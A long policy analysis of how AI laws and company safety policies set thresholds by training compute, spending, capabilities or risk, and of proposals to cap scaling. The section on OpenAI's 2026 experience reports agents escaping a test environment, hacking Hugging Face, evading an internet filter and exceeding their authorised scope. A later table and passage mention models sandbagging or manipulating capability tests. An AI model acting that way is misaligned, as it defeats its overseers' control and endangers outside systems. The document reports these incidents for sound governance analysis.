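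Whether that last claim is true depends on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to cover the leading companies, a spending threshold may work for years. If they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, a spending threshold goes out of date faster than a compute threshold, because better algorithms and cheaper chips both increase what a company can train for the same money. Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year and a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years. After two years, training an equally capable model would cost $5 million instead of $1 billion, so a spending threshold would be too high by a factor of 200 (10 × 10 × 2). A compute threshold would be too high by a factor of 100. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, cites pre-training compute as a proxy that went wrong, but it recommends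 that lawmakers be able to change any threshold that triggers audits.

Spending is also hard to measure. Suppose a company spends $1.5 billion a year on AI and says that 40% of it goes to ranking advertisements. By that account, its covered spending is $900 million and the law doesn't apply, but an inspector might find that the same engineers and chips also served its general-purpose models. Or suppose a company buys $1.5 billion of chips that will last five years. The sample statute doesn't specify whether all of that counts in the first year or only $300 million.

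Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with such tricks, for example through tests of common control in banking law, and that an attempt would be obvious among so few companies. This argument is convincing for shell companies, but less so for two independent firms that each spend $700 million and share their research. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has financial reasons to oppose such laws, suggests in *What counts as an AI startup* that companies could outsource their training costs. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts international banking rules to AI developers, also warns that fixed thresholds encourage companies to find ways around them.

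### The case for keeping compute

Three months before the Carnegie paper appeared, Arnold and Bernardo took the other side in their comments on California's draft report. They agreed with the draft that compute thresholds, combined with other metrics, were preferable "at present" to thresholds based on the developer. They argued that the special problems of advanced general-purpose models come from the models themselves, and that the companies that make them vary considerably.

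They also defend compute against the objection about reasoning models. Using more compute when answering improves results, but if two models use the same amount, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 suggests this pattern is less reliable between companies.

Arnold and Bernardo would address unfair burdens by adjusting the duties before moving the threshold. A law could exempt small businesses entirely or require reports from them but no evaluations. It could also lift the duties on a model that has fallen out of use, or one that months of deployment have shown to contribute little to a particular risk. Alongside compute, they prefer to use a test of capabilities, which they consider a better proxy for risk and easier to adapt to later developments.

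The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Compute and spending are both compromises of this kind, but compute relates more directly to the model and spending to the organisation that has to keep it safe.

### A small firm with a huge model, and a rich firm with modest ones

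The start-up in the earlier example raised $3 billion, earned $50 million last year and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. A compute threshold of 10^26 would cover it as soon as it started training. If it earned $10 million the year before and spent $800 million on AI research and development in each of the two years, it would have no duties under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, although its model may be among the largest in the world.

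The rich firm has $20 billion in revenue and spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI, but its largest model took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the spending threshold covers the firm while a compute threshold doesn't. Covering it could be a waste of effort if its models are mediocre, but a model trained with modest compute can still be capable, as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp shows. A firm that spends $2 billion a year may also have algorithms worth stealing.

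The $5 million audit from the earlier example would cost the start-up about 0.6% of its yearly AI budget and the rich firm 0.25%. Both can afford it, so cost doesn't justify exempting either. Covering the rich firm unnecessarily wastes some money and official attention, while missing the start-up could leave a dangerous model without any oversight. On these two cases alone, using a compute threshold leads to the less serious mistake.

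Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that their trigger covers too little, but they discuss a different danger, that weaker models many people can build might become able to help with biological weapons. They reply that the leading companies would still need special rules, and admit that they don't have a very good answer for everyone else. The start-up is an easier problem because lawmakers could cover it by lowering the sum to $500 million, though they would then also cover more firms with modest models.

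A test based on revenue leaves out money from investors, while one based on spending includes it once the company uses it for AI development. For example, DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion from investors in its first funding round, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026).

### Compute and money together

Two proposals from 2026 combine compute with money. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives with five co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to committees on 23 July, and CNA reported in October that Congress had not yet passed any federal AI law.

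The bill has three tiers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A company counts as a "large" developer if it also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a very large developer must also hire a licensed outside organisation to continually assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

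In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes to cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if they earn more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposal would cover Anthropic and its largest competitors. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the bill in November as an early, private draft.

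| Test | Start-up with one huge model | Rich firm with modest models |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, above 10^26 | Covered | Missed |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: above $1 billion a year | Missed | Covered |
| State laws: above 10^26, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Lighter duties only | Missed |
| FRONTIER Act: above 10^26, with heavier duties based on revenue and spending | Covered as a large developer | Missed |
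| Anthropic's framework: above 10^25, and either revenue or spending | Missed | Missed |
| Either 10^26 or $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered |

Adding a condition with "and" can only remove companies from a law's coverage. This helps if a compute threshold covers too many small companies, but it can't extend the law to efficient models below the threshold. Joining the conditions with "or" covers both test cases, but a company near either threshold must then track both its compute and its spending to be sure that the law doesn't apply.

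The FRONTIER Act handles the start-up better than the state laws because it counts spending and uses a longer period ($1 billion over three years, an average of $333 million a year). But because it also has a revenue condition, a laboratory that sells nothing and uses an enormous model only internally can never be a large developer, however much it spends. Such a laboratory would have only the lighter duties, although the Commerce Secretary could suspend its model, like any frontier developer's, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's proposal, either revenue or spending is enough, so the laboratory would be covered once it spent more than $1 billion a year.

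A new company can also far exceed the bill's compute threshold before its spending reaches $1 billion. Suppose it spends $500 million renting chips for one training run and $400 million on everything else. At Heim and Koessler's price, adjusted for cheaper chips, $500 million buys about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 2026, 14 times the threshold.

### Clarity, simplicity and burden

Revenue leaves little room for dispute, but AI spending needs a careful definition. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred" whether a company books them as expenses or as investments, which would settle much of the dispute about how to count chips that last five years. It also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company spending just under $1 billion could enter a higher tier by hiring more safety testers. Casper and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of incentive by exempting safety work.

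The combined test adds a financial test to the compute threshold, but most developers would never need to apply it. A student, for example, would only have to check that their training compute was below 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will have exceeded that threshold by the end of 2026, which would leave at most 24 companies needing to check their finances. The bill repeats the financial test on the first day of every month, so a developer's status can change during the year. Developers that newly qualify as large have at least 90 days to publish a framework and arrange an audit.

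The combined design does the most to keep the burden proportionate. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes, the cost of training already keeps small companies below a compute threshold, but that protection weakens as chips get cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's figures, 10^26 operations would cost about $9 million in 2030. The Center for Data Innovation calls covering harmless models a "compliance tax". A financial condition can spare small companies that tax without raising the compute threshold for large ones.

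The same condition exempts small companies from the heavier duties even when their models become dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct, because the responsible official must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. The official must also consider better algorithms, which can be a reason to lower a compute threshold. Anthropic's framework has a higher bar for small companies, but it acknowledges that dangerous models may someday need less compute and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

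## Can capability or risk thresholds do better?

A capability threshold applies to a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute or money went into it. Leading AI companies have written such thresholds into their own safety policies since 2023, so there is now some evidence of how they work in practice.

Most of these policies are conditional. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place before it releases the model or trains a stronger one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples. For instance, if a model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, a policy might require the company to block requests for such help and protect the model's parameters against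 theft.

The two safeguards in this example have different deadlines. The company needs the filter only once people can use the model, but a thief can copy the parameters as soon as they exist. Security therefore has to be ready before the model acquires the ability, or the company has to stop training. In that case, a capability threshold limits scaling, much as a compute cap would.

### Anthropic's first policy

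Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay releases, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

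To notice a dangerous ability in time, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It wanted the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still six times lower than the dangerous level. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the tests should give a warning from 10^25. A model that just avoids the warning at 9.9 × 10^24 would be tested again at just under 4 × 10^25, still below the dangerous level.

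Anthropic deliberately designed the tests to trigger a warning easily. For self-replication, it chose tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts at a task has about an even chance of passing it. Passing half the tasks triggered the warning.

But the safety margin depended on how well Anthropic knew where the danger began. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company considered the added risk minimal. Version 2.0 of the policy, from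 October 2024, dropped the fixed margin and extended the three-month period to six months.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company when it was uncertain about a model's capabilities. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. In May 2025 it activated its level 3 safeguards, including filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The rule is sensible when the safeguards are practical, as these were, but much harder to keep when nobody knows how to build the next set.

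### Why effective compute suits a company better than a law

Effective compute is meant to combine the precision of a compute count with the relevance of a capability test. Under version 2.2, a model had K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performed as well as the baseline would have if trained with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on data from fields such as coding and science.

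The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues gives an idea of the calculation. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, and a new method reduces the loss from L₀ to L₁ without using any more compute, then:

K = (L₀ / L₁)^(1 / 0.05) = (L₀ / L₁)^20

A 10% lower loss gives K ≈ 8.2, so the model is due for new tests even though its FLOP count has not changed. But K is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.04 instead of 0.05, the same improvement gives K ≈ 14, and with 0.06 it gives K ≈ 5.8.

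An error of that size does little harm inside a company that only wants to know when to test again, because the test just comes somewhat early or late. The company can also use its own older models as the baseline. A law would have to apply the measure to developers with different baselines and tests, who could give the same model different scores. Each developer would have a reason to choose the baseline and tests that gave the lowest score, and a regulator would need access to the older models to check the scores. Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than training compute but much harder to measure.

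Anthropic described measuring effective compute as an open research question. It could not express the gains from post-training as effective compute, so it counted calendar months instead. This is a serious gap now that so much improvement comes from post-training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, no longer schedules anything by effective compute. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

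### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The original pledge to pause had not depended on what competitors did, and the 2023 text said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry.

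Anthropic (2026) argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also gives two practical reasons: governments had done less than it hoped, and some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, a RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

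Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has to match them. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new pathogen, but couldn't automate AI research, would trigger neither promise. The first promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a fast competitor can end the delay even if nobody has made the model safer. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

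In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but competitors existed in 2023 too, and an unconditional promise is useful mainly because it holds when keeping it becomes difficult.

Anthropic's other reason for the rewrite, which matters more for legislators, is that its capability thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies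 finish.

The threshold for AI research has been just as difficult. In 2025 Anthropic put one threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level, but acknowledged that ruling it out required more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.4 has a higher threshold, which a model can reach in either of two ways:

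- it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost
- AI progress runs at double the usual rate, and automated research is a plausible cause.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold improvement a year, doubling the rate would require an 81-fold improvement in a year. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other things slow progress down by the same amount. Unlike a company, a legislature can't rewrite its definition every three months as it learns, and other developers would find it hard to plan around a law that changed that often.

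For most future safeguards, Anthropic has replaced fixed lists with a requirement for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. This is close to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument can cover safeguards invented after the policy was written. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, so it wants third parties to judge the arguments.

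### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during its development.

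In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines a High model as one that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A Critical model can find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. These definitions are much closer to the feared harm than a number of operations is, but they leave room for dispute about what counts as "meaningfully" assisting or how many systems are "many".

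Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, as well as automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. One of them is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's threshold refers to its entire research staff and allows five times the cost, so the same model could meet one company's threshold but not the other's.

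### What OpenAI's threshold did in 2026

OpenAI's framework had its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The written threshold therefore led OpenAI to slow down its most advanced model before release, without having confirmed that the model had Critical capabilities.

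Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the company's first pause in development over safety concerns. The threshold was only part of the reason. In July, in an incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI later described the pause as time to improve the isolation, monitoring and network controls of its training systems after the attack.

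The framework can explain why OpenAI held back Astra, but not why the pause covered other training or why it lasted two weeks rather than two months. Management decided the pause's scope and length. It also held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements for their training environment. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

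OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and AFP reported two days later that it had begun releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers. The framework permits a Critical model if its safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. In its safety documentation, OpenAI describes internal and external attempts to break the safeguards and claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that improvement wouldn't by itself show that Astra is safe enough.

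The events that followed had little to do with capability thresholds. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

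The *Preparedness Framework*'s three fields cover a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its tendencies. A model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor is more dangerous if it more often ignores the limits people set for it. A policy based only on cyber capability would have treated the two models alike. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already said in August that it was rewriting its safety rules.

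A rule for training could also apply to the training environment instead of the model. It could require a developer to present a safety case, before a reinforcement-learning run, that its agents cannot reach the internet or other companies' computers. Engineers can check much of this before the run starts, even though nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Neither of its two promises to delay development concerns incidents of this kind, so this was also management's decision.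 Managers at both companies were at times more cautious than their written rules required, but the public can't count on that continuing, because managers can end a voluntary pause whenever they like.

### Limits on the risk itself

A capability threshold is still only a proxy for harm, whereas a risk threshold sets a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

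*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended that Anthropic adopt limits of this kind. In the literature it surveyed, the maximum tolerable frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. IAPS thought the thresholds in Anthropic's first policy probably allowed more risk than that. It also recommended that companies limit the absolute risk that AI adds, not the relative increase. Doubling a chance of 1 in 10 million matters much less than doubling a chance of 1 in 100.

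Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people try to make a biological weapon each year, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000. A model that doubles each person's chance adds another 1 in 10,000, which is just within the loosest limit IAPS found and a million times higher than the strictest. If only ten people try, the added risk is a hundred times smaller, and nobody knows whether the true number is ten or 1,000.

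Aviation engineers can compare their risk estimates with a long record of flights and component failures, but there is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year could go centuries without producing one. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. But they also think that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an exciting model, that the risk was acceptable all along, and that it doesn't tie developers to safeguards that may turn out to be wrong.

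They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. In the example, a regulator that tolerates an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would require safeguards for any model that doubles an amateur's chance of success. Evaluators could look for an effect of that size by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, at least on parts of the task. If the regulator tolerated only a tenth of that risk, the threshold would be a 10% improvement, which would take a very large trial to detect. Starting from a risk threshold makes clear which assumptions the capability threshold depends on, even if they remain guesses. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to choose the level of risk.

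### Compute first, capability second

Koessler and colleagues would use training compute to select models for closer scrutiny, capabilities to determine which safeguards those models need, and risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds. The first part of this scheme is Heim and Koessler's two-stage filter, which allows a regulator to require some precautions based on compute alone, provided that it can lift them if tests show they are unnecessary.

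Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers release 1,000 models a year, of which five are dangerous. Forty models are above a compute threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. A thorough test costs $1 million, detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| | Test every model | Test only models above the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $40 million |
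| Dangerous models found, on average | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Harmless models flagged, on average | 99.5 | 3.6 |

If the regulator tests every model, only about 4% of the flagged models are dangerous, because nearly all the models tested are harmless. With the compute filter, half of the flagged models are dangerous. The filter saves money and makes a flag more reliable.

A two-stage law leaves the fifth dangerous model untested. Testing every model would find it, but would cost an extra $960 million and produce about 96 more false alarms. That is too much to prevent an ordinary harm but not a pandemic, so a two-stage law also needs a way to cover a suspicious small model, such as the European Commission's power to designate one. Heim and Koessler also suggest supplementing the compute threshold with the number of users, to cover the most widely used models.

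### Who can check the result?

The metrics that describe danger best are the hardest to verify.

| Metric | Measurement | Main way to game it | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Possible before training, to within a known error | Leaving work out of the count | Chip records, or the numbers of parameters and tokens |
| Effective compute | Needs baseline models and tests, and misses much of post-training | Choosing a favourable baseline | The older models and their test results |
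| Capability | Possible only once there is a model to test, and ambiguous near the threshold | Weak tests, or a model trained to underperform | The model without its safeguards, and experts to repeat the tests |
| Risk | Estimates can differ by orders of magnitude | Optimistic assumptions | Every assumption behind the estimate, and data that mostly do not exist |

Another problem with capability tests, Anthropic warns, is that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate them. A developer could then honestly report results that misstate what its system can do.

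IAPS mainly criticized Anthropic's first policy for setting thresholds that outsiders could not verify. It asked for numerical limits on risk, separate thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, a commitment to warn governments, and outside scrutiny of both the test methods and the results. The request for numbers is the weakest of these. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is clear, but an inspector is no better able than the company to find out whether a model exceeds it. Outside scrutiny would improve any of the thresholds in the table except perhaps training compute, which an inspector can calculate alone.

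Anthropic has since set separate thresholds for different dangers, but it no longer uses figures to define a catastrophe. Its first policy defined one as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while version 3.4 uses the term "in its plain meaning". The new policy automatically requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether both conditions are met. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a public or private review of any report. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and must see a nearly complete text, and in a public review they may publish their criticism. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions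 were right.

The law has begun to give company thresholds some force. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. A state can now punish a developer that ignores its own threshold, but the developer still writes that threshold, runs the tests and can change the text.

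In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would at least stop each company from defining the danger for itself. Congress would have to decide who runs the tests and what happens when results are unclear, as Anthropic's have been for biology. It would also need a way to choose which models to test, and a compute threshold is still the easiest.

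## What would a rule that limits scaling look like?

The compute thresholds now in force only trigger duties, and a developer that carries out those duties may train as large a model as it can afford. Several proposals would end that freedom. Anthony Aguirre and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit how much computation goes into a model. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would limit how fast companies improve their models.

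### Aguirre's two caps

Keep the Future Human (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two compute caps to prevent superintelligence. The total computation behind any output of a model may not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and an AI system may not run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached a hundredth of either cap, 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

The cap on speed restricts computation that a limit on training does not. A speed of 10^20 FLOP/s takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, the 800-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples could write about 60 million tokens a second. No single conversation comes near that speed, but a very large group of copies working on one task might. Regulators would have to decide which computations belong to one system. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* approximate a model's speed by the speed of the cluster that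 runs it, so a popular chatbot could appear to break the cap even though its customers' conversations are unrelated.

Aguirre chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more compute than had been used to train any model at the time. A cap at that level doesn't require anyone to give anything up at first, but it may already have become more restrictive. The earlier projections for late 2026 put the largest training runs at between half and two and a half times the cap.

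He also concedes that compute is an imprecise tool. Unless the caps were quite low, they probably wouldn't stop companies from building systems powerful enough to disrupt society. He would therefore add strict liability, under which developers of highly capable, autonomous and general systems pay for any harm their systems cause, even if the developers were careful. Developers that use no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow could claim an exemption.

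The appendixes count every computation that could have changed a model's output. A distilled model's total includes the compute used to train its teacher, but not the compute used for trial versions that people looked at and discarded. For the company with complete records, the total is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, between the totals under the European Commission's guidelines and under the principles of Casper and colleagues.

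Aguirre suggests that the US government begin by asking companies to stop any run above 10^27 FLOP and, within about a year, require registration of runs above 10^25 FLOP. An international agency could later adjust the cap, and might raise it if developers learned to prove that their models were safe.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's proposal is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

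| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| New model, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters. By the same rule, Aguirre's cap would allow a model of 2.9 trillion parameters.

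The limit on further training is lower because many models above 10^24 FLOP already exist, and anyone can download the open ones. The treaty can still prevent large improvements to those models, even though it can't remove them. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer could train Llama 3.1 405B on another 41 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what Meta used for pre-training.

Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors would check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, running at half its peak speed in a low-precision format, needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An undeclared cluster of the permitted size could easily cross the monitoring threshold, but would take impractically long to reach the threshold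 for the ban on new models. The limit on further training is easier to evade, because the same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

The draft allows exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the head of the treaty's technical body considers safe. Some of these projects could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

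In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Neither country could loosen the limit by itself, which gives each some assurance about the other. But either could block a lower threshold that better algorithms had made necessary.

To keep the thresholds useful for longer, the draft also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Otherwise, if efficiency triples each year, as the draft assumes, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today could be trained in about two years with too little compute to fall under the ban. It would happen sooner if Scher's own higher estimate is right. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress that needs no extra compute.

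### Why the ban is below the frontier

Heim and Koessler advised setting higher thresholds for stricter requirements, because a crude measure covers many harmless models. The draft treaty attaches the strictest possible consequence to a threshold that DeepSeek-V3 already exceeded in 2024, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP.

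The two positions differ mainly in the harm they expect from a missed model. In the earlier example with ten invented models, lowering a ban's threshold to 10^25 FLOP was worthwhile only if the five models it removed were worth less than $8 million each. Suppose one of the five has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe valued at $1,000 trillion. The expected harm is then $1 trillion, and lowering the threshold is worthwhile unless the models are worth more than $200 billion each. With stakes this high, needless prohibitions hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure.

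Scher and colleagues also want a margin for uncertainty, because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and algorithms will improve between the drafting of a treaty and its entry into force.

A dangerous model is also much harder to control once it exists. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A country that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that no copies were left. Stopping one training run is therefore easier than watching every small cluster that might run the trained model.

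The ban is less restrictive than its threshold suggests, because people could continue to use existing models. Arms control also has precedents for limits below the current maximum. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Models trained with well over 10^24 FLOP have been in use since 2023 without causing the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. This suggests that the threshold is lower than it needs to be for the algorithms of those years. Scher and colleagues would partly agree, since they set it below the point where they expected danger and describe their numbers as guesses. They chose 10^24 to leave a wide safety margin, and a government that considers catastrophe less likely could reasonably choose a narrower one.

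### Halts and compute shares

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four options for American law, none of which sets a limit in FLOP. Three regulate what companies do with their chips or models, and the fourth regulates risk directly.

The simplest option is a temporary halt. One way to impose it is to require companies to use all their compute for external inference (answering outside customers' requests). An auditor would only have to check whether any chips were doing something else. The requirement would stop all frontier training, but companies might generate data for later training, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project sees a halt as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

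A rule could also set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making its models more capable. Suppose a company's only chips were the 16,384 in Meta's Llama cluster. With 5% of them, the training run that takes 67 days on the full cluster would take about 3.7 years.

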